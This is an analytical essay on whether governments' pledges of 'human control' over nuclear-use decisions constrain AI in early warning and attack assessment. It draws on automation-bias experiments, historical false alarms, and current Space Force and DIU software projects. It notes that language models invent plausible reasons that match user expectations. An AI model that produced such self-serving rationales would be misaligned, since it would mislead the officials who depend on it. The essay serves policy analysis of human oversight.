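The phrase "in the loop" has meaning because it excludes the officer with a veto. If that officer faints, the assessment still goes up, but the five-second officer's alert would stop if that officer fainted. This is a real safeguard against a machine acting alone.

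Keeping a human in the loop is a much weaker safeguard against a machine that is wrong. Five seconds might be plenty for an officer who has watched a crisis build for an hour and knows the sensors well. An officer who has just sat down has time to press a key, but not to judge whether the machine is right. Both officers are "in the loop", and only the words "judgement" and "meaningful" give any reason to treat them differently.

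The leader's case is the hardest because no one could call the leader absent or powerless, yet the leader can't tell a good summary from a bad one. According to *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), large language models, the technology behind chatbots, sometimes invent reasons for a recommendation, and those reasons tend to match what the user expects. The paper cites experiments in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. Adding the program's reasons to the summary could therefore make the leader more confident without improving the decision.

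The wording of a display matters too. Probasco and colleagues contrast a display that gives "a 90% chance of an uprising" with one that reports how often unrest followed certain indicators in the past. The second lets the reader ask whether the current case resembles earlier ones, though for a nuclear attack there are hardly any earlier cases to compare.

### Presence is not control

Critics of the pledges argue from cases like these that a person controls a decision only if they have time to consider it, information that lets them check what the machine tells them, and a practical ability to refuse. The pledges mention none of these as part of the human's role, so a government could keep to the wording without providing any of them. Su and colleagues report that some experts conclude such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless benchmarks and rules accompany them.

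The ability to refuse is the easiest of the three conditions to overlook, because nearly everyone formally has it. In practice, an officer who overrules a warning system may be breaking procedure. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, recounts that the Soviet officer who dismissed a false alarm in 1983 received an official reprimand, even though he turned out to be right.

A government lawyer would reply that this is pedantic. When states promise human control, they mean competent control by trained people with working equipment, which is too obvious to need saying. A one-sentence pledge is also the wrong place for operating procedures, many of which are secret. This is a fair point about intentions, since no government is likely to have written its pledge in order to put an uninformed officer in charge of a launch.

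But the US government does spell out what competence requires when it regulates conventional weapons. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires realistic testing and regular reviews of training. Classified rules may well set the same requirements for nuclear command, but then the safeguard would come from those rules rather than the pledge, and a foreign government could not learn about them by reading the pledge.

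The lawyer's reply also assumes that competent people with good intentions will exercise control. Whether they do depends on how people respond to advice from a machine, which researchers have tested.

### What people do with a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even though it deserves trust. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both among 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The Chinese and Russian participants all lived in cities.

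Participants saw a partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and did so in 23% of the rounds with advice.

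In the researchers' statistical model, people with a moderate background in AI switched most often on a machine's advice, 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. People who had got every practice round right switched less often on an AI's advice than those who had got none right (18% of the time, compared with more than 25%).

Some of the deference these numbers measure was sensible, since the advice was often correct. In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separate good deference from bad. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture was enough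 to check the advice.

The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages understate the problem because they include many trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers modelled only the trials with wrong advice, the chance of abandoning a correct answer to follow it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. Training, or whatever else distinguishes the cadets, seems to reduce the problem a good deal without eliminating it.

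Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials, with almost no difference between cadets and civilians. Kahn and colleagues caution that some of this may have been confidence in a first answer rather than distrust of the machine. Still, the result counts against the view that a human beside a computer will simply approve whatever appears on the screen. They also cite the American warship USS Vincennes, whose crew had full power to overrule the ship's combat system. In 1988 the crew rejected the system's correct identification of a civilian airliner and shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

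Applying these percentages to nuclear command would be rash. The cadets were volunteers earning a little course credit, no lives depended on their answers, and classifying an aircraft is much simpler than assessing an attack. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. This is a serious gap because a warning officer's computer might miss a real attack.

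Two of the findings do bear on nuclear systems. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, 8.5% of the time against 4.6%. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. Presumably any state that puts AI into nuclear warning will first test it thoroughly and tell its officers so. Those officers would have good reason to trust the system, and would probably be slower to notice when it failed.

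#### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and incoming missiles. In 2003, two accidents involving the system killed three people on its own side. According to Horowitz and Kahn, its automated tracking failed, and so did the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The units' established practice of relying on the automated settings by default made it worse.

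Messmer cites the same episode as one in which the Patriot shot down friendly aircraft "despite human operators being in the loop". If crews were relying on automated settings, "on the loop" might describe some of what they did more accurately. Informed people can still disagree about the label more than twenty years after the accident. Under either label, trained operators were present and able to intervene, and the missiles still hit friendly aircraft.

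Critics often use a more recent example that is less well established. Jeong and Yeo, in *Preventing Blind Trust*, repeat reports that Israeli operators spent as little as 20 seconds checking each target that a system called Lavender had proposed in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the confidence level that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders set a low standard and the system applied it. That would be a failure of policy, which giving operators more time to check each target would not have fixed.

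### Russia's objection, and two glossaries

Russia rejects much of this vocabulary. In a 2024 submission on autonomous weapons, Russia called it "inappropriate" to bring "meaningful human control" and "form and degree of human involvement" into the discussion, arguing that such categories have no general relation to law and only politicize the debate. In its later reply to the United Nations on military AI, it also objected to "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and to the group "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability". In a June 2026 paper, it refers back to that reply as its position of principle (Russian Federation, 2026).

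Russia accepts human control in principle. In an earlier working paper, it committed itself to human control over autonomous weapons, however "advanced" they become. The 2024 submission lists ways to achieve this, including timely intervention and deactivation, tests in realistic conditions, control over manufacturing and disposal, and letting only people who have mastered the procedures operate the system.

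Russia is right on the facts, because no treaty defines these terms and governments use them differently. Undefined terms can still be useful. Lawyers routinely work with words such as "reasonable", whose meaning courts and officials fill in case by case. But nuclear command has no court and publishes no cases, so nothing would clarify what "meaningful" requires over time. Russia's own list is in some ways better than the adjective it rejects, because an inspector could check whether operators had passed a course or whether a system had an off switch. But a state could satisfy several items on the list without a human looking at any particular warning. Russia's statement about its own nuclear weapons also uses the sort of language it rejects.

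One Russian official has been more specific. According to Su and colleagues, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate its land-based nuclear missiles, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He said nuclear weapons need "constant human attention", and that specialists had not yet fully studied even the AI his forces were introducing for routine tasks. His position sets a stronger standard than most of the pledges, but the word "currently" makes it depend on the state of the technology.

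The United States and China have the same problem in two languages. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run the unofficial dialogue that produced the American glossary. The two teams decided that each would write its own glossary, so that each could see exactly what the other meant. The American one appeared in August 2024, less than three months before Biden and Xi affirmed "human control" in Lima. The American glossary has since grown twice, most recently in January 2026, but still has no separate entry for "human control", "involvement" or "human in the loop".

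Parallel glossaries help identify disagreements but don't settle them. Jeong and Yeo noted that the two sides had not agreed on a common glossary, and they urged both governments to work out what "meaningful" control requires. They thought the Chinese experts had begun to define the concept while the Americans had left it out, but the current American glossary contains the three-part definition. Neither document binds a government, and Brookings states that its definitions are not official. American and Chinese officers who wanted to know what their presidents had promised in Lima could consult their own experts, but they would find no text that both sides had agreed on.

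## What "the decision" and "informing and executing" include

American and Chinese officials have no agreed definition of "human control" or of "the decision to use nuclear weapons", the phrase that sets the scope of what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima. Suppose a program judges that a missile attack is real, and the president believes it and orders a strike. Both governments would say that a human has to give the order. Whether they also promised anything about the program depends on where "the decision" begins.

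### Two readings of "the decision"

On the narrow reading, the decision is the moment when the person with legal authority orders nuclear use. On the broad reading, it is the whole process that produces the order, including the warning, the attack assessment, the emergency conference and the list of options.

Ordinary English favours the narrow reading. "The decision" is singular, and people normally distinguish a decision from the reports and meetings that led to it. The best textual argument for the broad reading is the phrase "control over". Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision instead of saying that only a human may decide, and control may require more. A juror who has heard only the prosecution's witnesses decides the case, but it would be odd to say that the juror controls the outcome.

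US military doctrine supports something in between. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, sets out the official definitions of the five functions of nuclear command in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). "Decision-making" comprises "assessment, review, and consultation" on nuclear use, which is wider than the president's order. Planning and situation monitoring are separate functions. On these definitions, the decision would include the emergency conference but not the satellites or the drafting of war plans. Attack assessment could belong to either decision-making or situation monitoring, because the word "assessment" appears in both definitions. However, a Chinese official has no particular reason to read the phrase through American doctrine.

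Other states' documents don't settle whether "the decision" includes the inputs to it. India separates the two, since only its Political Council can authorize nuclear use, while its Executive Council provides inputs. In Su and colleagues' reading, Russia's nuclear doctrine treats the receipt of data on missile launches as one of the key actions on the way to nuclear use.

The contrast with the three-power formula is better evidence. That formula covers actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions. If a decision already included informing it, the word "informing" would add nothing. The Americans had used this longer wording in 2022 but accepted a shorter one in Lima. China never adopted the longer wording, so the contrast is stronger evidence of what the Americans understood than of what Xi's officials understood.

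The official record of the Lima meeting likewise suggests that "the decision" does not include warning software. According to Su and colleagues, the two presidents also stressed "the need to consider carefully the potential risks" of military AI. That is a much weaker commitment than human control, and it seems to be the one that covers AI in a warning centre. If "the decision" had included warning software, the presidents would already have promised human control of that software, and a promise to consider its risks would have added little.

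Two former US officials discussed the texts in *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk podcast conversation. Chris McGuire, who worked on the question for the National Security Commission on AI and then at the White House, said that people sometimes misstate the policy as "no AI in NC3", which he called "profoundly wrong". He wants AI throughout the warning systems, with the president still pressing the button. Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control on the National Security Council, called the Lima statement "much simpler" and "less expansive" than the Nuclear Posture Review. Both men are American and were speaking from memory. Vaddi, for example, placed the British and French pledge after the Posture Review, but it came three months earlier.

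McGuire would narrow the promise further. He thinks a human must make the *initial* decision to use nuclear weapons, but that once the weapons start flying "all bets are off", and AI might then be making even some decisions on nuclear use. The Lima wording doesn't support this, because it has no word like "initial" and a second strike also needs a decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan reads the promise too broadly when he describes the two presidents as agreeing that AI must never replace human judgement in the "authorization or execution" of a launch, since the affirmation does not mention execution.

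The narrow reading is therefore better, though the broad reading is also reasonable. The two governments' later conduct could have shown which reading they meant, but in mid-2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* found it unclear whether either had taken any steps in line with the statement.

### The argument from inputs

There is also a case for the broad reading that doesn't depend on grammar:

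1. A decision depends on what the decider hears.
2. Whoever shapes what the decider hears shares control of the decision.
3. So control of the decision requires some control of its inputs.

If this is right, a government's promise of human control over the decision includes some human control over warnings and advice, just as a promise to keep a patient alive includes feeding the patient. This is true even if the drafters did not notice it.

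Shanahan's main argument in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) is that a machine with the power to launch may be a smaller danger than AI that ends up "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up their decisions.

The first premise is hard to deny in a fast crisis, since a president cannot see the missiles for themselves. It is weaker when leaders have days or weeks, because they can question the analysts, call the other side or wait. Vaddi adds that nuclear use is "inherently a political decision", which draws on a president's own experience and feelings. He is right that sensor data cannot settle whether to retaliate, but political judgement has to start from some account of the facts. A president with excellent political judgement could still start a nuclear war if they wrongly believed that hundreds of warheads were on the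 way.

The second premise is the weak one, because influence is not the same as control. A weather forecast influences whether a captain sails, but the forecaster does not share command of the ship. The captain can look at the sky, get a second forecast or stay in port another day. Influence comes closer to control when the decision-maker cannot check the input and would choose differently if it changed.

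The word "sharing" also suggests that the machine has goals, which the argument doesn't require. Humans can lose control of a decision without anything else gaining it, as a driver can lose control of a car on ice. A more careful premise would be that humans lack control of a decision to the extent that it depends on an input no human can check. The conclusion still follows, but only for inputs that could change the decision and that people can't check in the time they have.

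#### The objection that leaders never controlled their inputs

One could reply that leaders have always relied on inputs they don't control. Presidents have never operated early-warning satellites themselves, and *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) notes that Cold War warning systems already contained some automation. So either no leader has ever controlled a nuclear decision, in which case the pledges are empty, or a leader can control the decision without controlling its inputs.

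But the pledges promise *human* control, which need not be control by the leader personally. In the Cold War systems that Saltini describes, machines passed information to people in the chain of command, who were responsible for assessing whether an attack was under way. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes a similar arrangement in today's American systems, in which semi-automated equipment detects and tracks possible launches and human operators interpret the output. The inputs to the president's decision are therefore under human control, even though the president doesn't control them. If a program takes over these people's judgement and nobody can check it in time, the president may notice no difference, but humans together control less of the decision than before.

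The objection limits what the argument can prove. Warning systems have always applied some thresholds automatically, such as how bright a flash must be before a satellite reports it. Nobody could have a person check every such step, and if the pledges were read to require that, every warning system ever built would violate them. The argument is strongest where a program does what analysts used to do and turns data into a claim that an attack is real.

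It has even more force when the leader doesn't know that a program was involved. In his 2025 article, Shanahan warns that nuclear decision-makers may be unaware that AI in intelligence systems outside nuclear command is shaping their understanding. He would at least require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort and would give leaders modest control over inputs, since a president who knows where a claim came from can ask whether anyone has checked it.

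This argument is about what control requires, which Biden and Xi may not have thought through. It makes the broad reading of their words reasonable but does not show that either of them intended it.

### "Informing", and decisions that nobody makes

The argument from inputs is unnecessary for the three-power formula, because "informing" already covers steps before authorization. Warning, attack assessment and the briefing of the president all inform a decision in the ordinary sense, and on most readings a list of options does too.

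The word also covers systems outside NC3. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to Shanahan, and far more ordinary military networks and sensors feed into them or could. His examples of AI outside nuclear command include Project Maven, the Pentagon program that uses computer vision to analyse imagery. France, the United Kingdom and the United States did not limit their promise to nuclear command systems, so an ordinary intelligence office's analysis could fall under it if it reached the president's briefing. This is an advantage over a pledge about "AI in NC3", which would not cover that office's work.

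The formula's words "concerning nuclear weapons employment" are also broad, because they cover a decision *not* to use nuclear weapons as well as a decision to use them. The Lima text refers only to the decision to use them.

That difference matters for software that discards data. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, was developing a machine-learning program for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. If such a program wrongly discarded a real missile's track, no alarm would sound, no conference would meet and the president would not be asked to decide anything. It is hard to see how human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" could apply when no such decision came up. Under the three-power formula, an official could argue that discarding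 the track was critical to informing a decision, because it kept information from the president. The argument is a little strained, because the formula still seems to assume that someone makes a decision.

### "Critical": one program, two tests

The word "critical" narrows "informing", which would otherwise cover every intelligence report. No state has defined "critical", and the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits on how AI tools might be used in nuclear operations.

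A current American project shows how much the word leaves open. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, was inviting companies to propose software that would combine satellite images, radar, live video and classified intelligence into one picture of missile and space threats. The call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, specifies that data should reach the display within five seconds, ideally two. The software would have to attach a confidence score and a record of sources to its results.

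*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as a missile defence tool, and DIU's project description doesn't mention nuclear command. Agahi discusses it as a possible aid to nuclear early warning. Suppose the software works and the Pentagon connects it to the warning centres.

One test of whether the program is critical is whether removing it would change the decision. For example, satellites might detect a tight cluster of objects, which the program reports with high confidence as thirty warheads heading for the missile silos. Without the program, the duty officers would have reported an unknown number of objects with an uncertain destination. If the president would launch the silo missiles after the first report but wait for radar after the second, the program is clearly critical by this test.

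Another test is whether there is a backup. If the program crashed, the officers could still assess the attack, though more slowly, by using the separate satellite and radar displays and telephoning the sensor sites. Engineers often use "critical" in this sense, for a part whose failure stops the whole machine. By this test the same program is not critical, so a government could run it without any human involvement and still keep its promise.

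Neither test is very good. Saltini sensibly recommends redundant systems alongside AI, so that nuclear command still works if one part fails. But a backup mainly helps when people know they need it. They can easily notice when a program stops, but if it keeps running and reports a false attack, they have no reason to turn to the backup.

Under the removal test, whether a program is critical depends on the circumstances. In a massive attack that every sensor detects, removing the program would change nothing, so it isn't critical. The test also fails when two programs report the same false attack. Removing either one would leave the other's report in place and the president's decision unchanged, so neither would count as critical, though together they caused the launch. A government could thus exempt a faulty program from the pledge by installing a second one with the same fault.

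A better test would be whether a wrong output could change the decision before anyone caught it. The sensor-fusion program would probably count as critical under that test, because its purpose is to find connections that analysts would miss, at a speed they can't match. But the three-power formula gives no basis for choosing this test over the other two.

The word "actions" leaves another gap, because someone has to decide how finely to divide the process. If the whole attack assessment is one action, a human is involved, because the commander of NORAD judges the result. But if combining the sensor data counts as a separate action, no human is involved in it, and two seconds is too short for one to be. This difference matters in practice for the DIU project, whose software would send results both to screens that people read and directly to automated command systems. The call asks for alerts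 that can support a human analyst, a human supervisor or a fully automated process. A government that counted the whole assessment as one action could use all three and still say that a person was involved in every critical action.

### Covered, arguable, uncovered

Three verdicts are enough to compare the pledges on cases like this. A pledge *covers* a case when its words plainly apply to it. The case is *arguable* when the words apply on one reasonable reading but not on another, and *uncovered* when they apply on no reasonable reading. A reading is reasonable if it fits the grammar and doesn't make the other words in the sentence pointless or rule out practices the government was obviously content to continue.

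The verdicts concern only which cases a pledge covers. A government can break a pledge that covers a case, or keep it with a human who is barely alert. Secret rules or habit may also keep people in control in cases that no pledge covers.

| Act | US–China formula | Three-power formula | 2022 US Posture Review | Section 1638(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program combines warning data | arguable | arguable | arguable | uncovered |
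| The leader gives the order | covered | covered | covered | arguable |
| Crews validate the launch message | uncovered | covered | covered | covered |
| Crews launch the weapon | uncovered | covered | covered | covered |
| An uncrewed vehicle steers to a preset target | uncovered | arguable | arguable | arguable |
| An uncrewed vehicle chooses its own target | uncovered | covered | covered | covered |
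| The leader orders a stop | uncovered | arguable | covered | arguable |

The three-power formula does not allow a machine to decide in the leader's place, although read literally it covers only the acts that inform a decision and the acts that execute it, not the act of deciding. This is because the formula refers to "sovereign decisions", which are decisions of a state acting through its lawful leaders, and because giving the order is also the first step in executing the decision. Section 1638 presupposes that the president decides, and its requirement of human action applies to what happens next.

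### "Executing": from the launch message to the uncrewed vehicle

"Executing" covers the work that follows the order. US doctrine puts this work under "force direction", which, Shanahan reports, means implementing decisions on the "execution, termination, destruction, and disablement" of nuclear weapons.

The three-power formula clearly covers message validation. When missile crews compare an incoming order with their sealed codes, the check is critical on almost any test, since it determines whether the crews treat the order as genuine. Congress also named validation in section 1638. The Lima text doesn't cover it, because the leader has already decided by the time a crew opens the safe. A program that compared the codes and fired the missiles would not breach the Lima affirmation, since it would leave human control over the decision intact.

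Launch works the same way. Vaddi imagines a president who approves "option 1A", after which autonomous systems already in the region find their targets without a separate approval for each. He stresses that no American nuclear delivery system can do this now, and he is thinking perhaps 30 years ahead. A single human approval at the start would satisfy the Lima text. Vaddi thinks section 1638 requires more, because "positive human actions" suggests that a theatre commander would also have to be involved in each decision to execute. He says this goes beyond the earlier texts. It does go beyond the Lima text, but the Posture Review already covered executing the president's decisions.

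The word "executing" is harder to apply after launch. Steering a missile is critical to the strike, and computers have always done it. The three governments described their promise as consistent with long-standing policy, so they can't have meant that a person should steer the warhead. They probably meant acts that leave something to decide, which steering a ballistic missile to a fixed target does not.

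An uncrewed vehicle may leave much to be decided after launch. Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. The journey would take far longer than a missile's half-hour flight. McGuire says the United States has long been concerned about Poseidon, partly because of the risk of accidental use and escalation. Russia has not published how much of the journey or the attack the vehicle would control by itself.

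If officers fix the target before launch and the vehicle only navigates to it, the navigation resembles missile guidance, though over a much longer and less predictable route, and it is arguable whether "executing" covers it. But if the vehicle selects among several targets or determines whether to detonate, that is plainly part of executing a nuclear decision, and the three-power formula would require human control of it.

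Russia never joined that formula, so it would apply only if Britain, France or the United States built a weapon like Poseidon. Russia's own statement that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in "the field of nuclear weapons" covers Poseidon but sets a loose standard. China's white paper would cover a Chinese equivalent more clearly than the Lima text would, because an armed underwater drone is a weapons system whatever "relevant" means.

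The Lima text would matter in one situation, where a vehicle put to sea on patrol with no order to attack and later attacked on its own judgement. The machine would then have made the decision to use a nuclear weapon, which even the narrow reading rules out. McGuire would go further and accept a "bright line" against fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. He presents this as a possible addition to the line around the decision to use nuclear weapons, which suggests that he doesn't think the existing promise includes it.

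### The order to stop

Only the American texts explicitly mention the order to stop, using the verb "terminate". The three-power formula covers it by implication at most, and the Lima text doesn't cover it because it mentions only the decision to use the weapons.

The Posture Review also applies "informing" to decisions to "terminate." Suppose the president has ordered a launch because of satellite data, and radar then finds no missiles. Telling the president this is critical to informing a decision to stop, so the Review requires a human in the loop for the correction as well as for the original warning.

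That requirement could rule out even software that automatically froze the launch messages whenever the radars contradicted the satellites, because no human would be in the loop for the stop. A government lawyer could answer that an automatic freeze isn't a decision by the president, so the Review doesn't apply, but the same argument would also exempt an automatic launch. People worried mainly about accidents might prefer to require a human to start a nuclear strike but let a machine halt one. Military planners would object that an enemy who learned how to trigger the freeze could disable the silo missiles without attacking them. None of the pledges distinguishes between a machine that can launch and one that can only stop a launch.

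## Early warning and attack assessment

Whether "informing" a decision includes the work of the warning centres matters most when the warning is wrong. A president can give the launch order in person, after a proper conference, in response to an attack that never happened. Officers in the warning centres have to catch the mistake before the order is given, and they depend on machines for most of their information.

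### From a hot plume to a grade of confidence

The satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust plume, which stands out in infrared against the ground and clouds during the few minutes that a large rocket engine burns. Software links successive detections into a track that gives the missile's position, heading and acceleration. It then compares the track with the known behaviour of different missiles. When the engine burns out, the plume disappears and the older warning satellites lose the missile. Crews then have to extrapolate its path until a radar detects it.

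Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025) counted six satellites of the main American type in orbit and four planned to replace them. According to GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, the Pentagon is also developing a constellation of at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit to detect and track missiles.

Infrared sensors also respond to many things that aren't missiles. Civilian agencies use the same satellites to study wildfires and geologic activity, according to a Department of the Air Force directive, and sunlight reflected off clouds can look like a missile's plume. Radars work by timing the echoes of radio pulses, so fires and sunlight don't cause false alarms, but other objects can. In October 1960, the American radar in Greenland gave a false warning of missiles when its pulses bounced off the rising Moon, an error that an infrared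 sensor would have been very unlikely to make.

The American system requires the two kinds of sensor to agree because they tend to make different mistakes. Engineers call this requirement "dual phenomenology". In another directive, the Department of the Air Force states that neither satellite warnings nor radar data can "by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*, an analysis of a released military instruction, describes how STRATCOM uses satellite and radar data together to set the threat level of a possible missile.

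The same analysis describes a reliance on "stereo coverage", in which two satellites see one plume from different angles. This locates the missile more accurately, and a glint of sunlight that causes a false detection by one satellite will usually miss the other. But both satellites detect only heat, so a real heat source other than a missile could cause a false detection by both.

A crew of three runs the missile warning mission at the Greenland radar and sends its assessment through the Missile Warning Center and NORAD, according to a video caption on the page for U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* reported that when satellites detect a threatening launch, Space Force crews share alerts within minutes or even seconds.

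Officers then grade their confidence in their conclusion. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) says that "medium or high confidence" of a threat leads to a call to the White House. The grade is a judgement about whether the sensors are working properly, whether the tracks behave like missiles, and whether an attack makes sense at that moment. It has no published numerical meaning, so outsiders can't tell whether "high" means 70% or 99%.

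### Three false alarms

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, STRATCOM's predecessor, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president on board. Duty officers checked with the warning sites, learned that no satellite or radar had detected a launch, and concluded within about six minutes that there was no attack. The false warning came from a test scenario that had somehow got into the live warning computers. The Air Force later moved such testing to a separate site.

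On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 220. Bomber crews started their engines. The officers had good reason to doubt the warning, because the numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense for a real attack and NORAD's sensors had detected no missiles. The false alarm came from messages that NORAD's computers constantly sent to test the communication lines. These had the same layout as attack reports, with zeros for the number of missiles, and a failing chip was turning some of the zeros into twos. The fault caused another alarm three days later.

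In both American cases the sensors worked, but the computers that carried and displayed their data introduced errors. Officers caught the errors because they could check directly with the sensor sites. Falcone and colleagues open their article with a fictional sergeant in 2028 who can't do this because new machine-learning tools have made the raw data inaccessible. A crew without that access would have had a much harder time catching the 1979 error.

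The alarm of 26 September 1983 was different because the sensors themselves had failed. Soviet satellites registered sunlight and clouds as the launch of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was probably false and did not report an attack. According to Messmer, Petrov thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the warning system was new and relatively untested.

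Petrov could not check the satellite alarm against radar in time, because real missiles would still have been below the Soviet radars' horizon. He later recalled that the computer had given the alarm its highest reliability rating. He doubted the alarm because of what he knew about war plans and the system's history, which the satellite data did not include.

Petrov's reasoning was good but not conclusive. A war could conceivably have begun with a few missiles aimed at Moscow's command posts, and he later said he had been far from sure.

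### What one alarm is worth

A hypothetical example shows why the second sensor matters so much. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million, and that each sensor raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000 and never misses a real attack. In a million days, about 2,700 years, each sensor would detect one real attack and raise about 100 false alarms. The chance that any one sensor's alarm is real is therefore 1 in 101, or about 1%.

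If the sensors are independent, both raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. A hundred real attacks would occur in the same period. An alarm from both sensors is therefore real 100 times out of 101, or about 99% of the time.

The general rule is:

chance that the attack is real = *p* / (*p* + *q*)

Here *p* is the chance of an attack that day and *q* is the chance that every sensor the officers rely on raises a false alarm that day. (Strictly, *q* applies only to days without an attack, but that makes almost no difference here.)

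Now suppose that both sensors' data pass through shared software, which copies 1% of the first sensor's errors to the second. If the first sensor is wrong on one day in 10,000, joint false alarms occur about once in a million days, as often as real attacks, so an alarm from both sensors is real only about half the time. The officers would still see two sensors agree and would have no obvious reason to be less confident. Tests might also miss the problem, since 99% of the first sensor's errors would not be copied.

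The table adds a case in which AI removes 80% of each sensor's false alarms.

| Sensors raising the alarm | Chance of a false alarm per day | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 10,000 | about 1% |
| Two, independent | 1 in 100 million | about 99% |
| Two, shared software repeats 1% of errors | about 1 in 1 million | about 50% |
| One, with 80% fewer false alarms | 1 in 50,000 | about 5% |
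| Two, independent, each with 80% fewer | 1 in 2.5 billion | above 99.9% |
| Two, each with 80% fewer, shared software repeats 1% | about 1 in 5 million | about 83% |

An officer would be better off with the old pair of independent sensors than with the improved pair that shares software, even though each improved sensor is five times less prone to false alarms. When both sensors report an attack, the attack is 99% likely to be real with the old pair and 83% likely with the improved pair. To match the old pair, the shared software could repeat no more than about one in 2,000 of one sensor's false alarms in the other.

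The result depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If the chance that day is one in 1,000, as it might be in a severe crisis, an alarm from a single sensor means about a 91% chance of attack. Analysts are therefore right to weigh the international situation. But a false alarm is also most dangerous during a crisis, because it seems far more credible then, even though the sensor is no more accurate.

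Petrov's point about the five missiles, by contrast, lowers the probability that an attack is real. If false alarms usually show a handful of missiles, while only one real attack in a hundred would begin that way, the 1% probability based on a single sensor falls to about 0.01%.

These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones. For one alarm to confirm another, both would have to arrive within minutes and agree on the number and direction of the missiles. Unrelated errors would rarely do this, so the model overstates the risk they pose, but shared software could easily produce errors that match in all these ways.

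### What is in service and what is planned

The newest American warning software known to be in service doesn't clearly count as AI. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, announced that operators had accepted a new program for processing infrared satellite data, part of a system called FORGE. In the announcement, the command promised better sensor processing and faster detection but didn't mention AI. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery* describes the new version, accepted in September 2025, as "more automated".

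The best-documented use of machine learning is Northrop Grumman's program to reduce false tracks. Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, the program removed 80% of the false ones and none of the real ones. The Space Force planned to accept the program for operations by March 2025 but does not appear to have publicly confirmed that it did.

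It is also unclear whether operators would see every track. Sodders describes the aim as fewer false events "presented to operators", which suggests that the program hides tracks. But Northrop Grumman's John Stengel told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the program still shows doubtful tracks to the operator, who makes the decision. Stengel was promoting his company's product, and both descriptions date from before it was finished. If the program hides a track by mistake, an officer has no chance to correct the error, as they could with a wrong label.

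The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) project to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data is at a much earlier stage. DIU requested proposals, due on 24 September 2026, for software that explains its reasoning and attributes events to "specific threat actors", which is a large part of attack assessment. It asks companies to document their training and test data so that the government can evaluate the models, and favours software that can retrain while in use. A successful prototype could lead to a production contract without further competition, so the software might move quickly from trial to service.

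In March 2026 the head of STRATCOM, Admiral Richard Correll, said that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help to analyse and interpret "vast data streams". The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes his statement.

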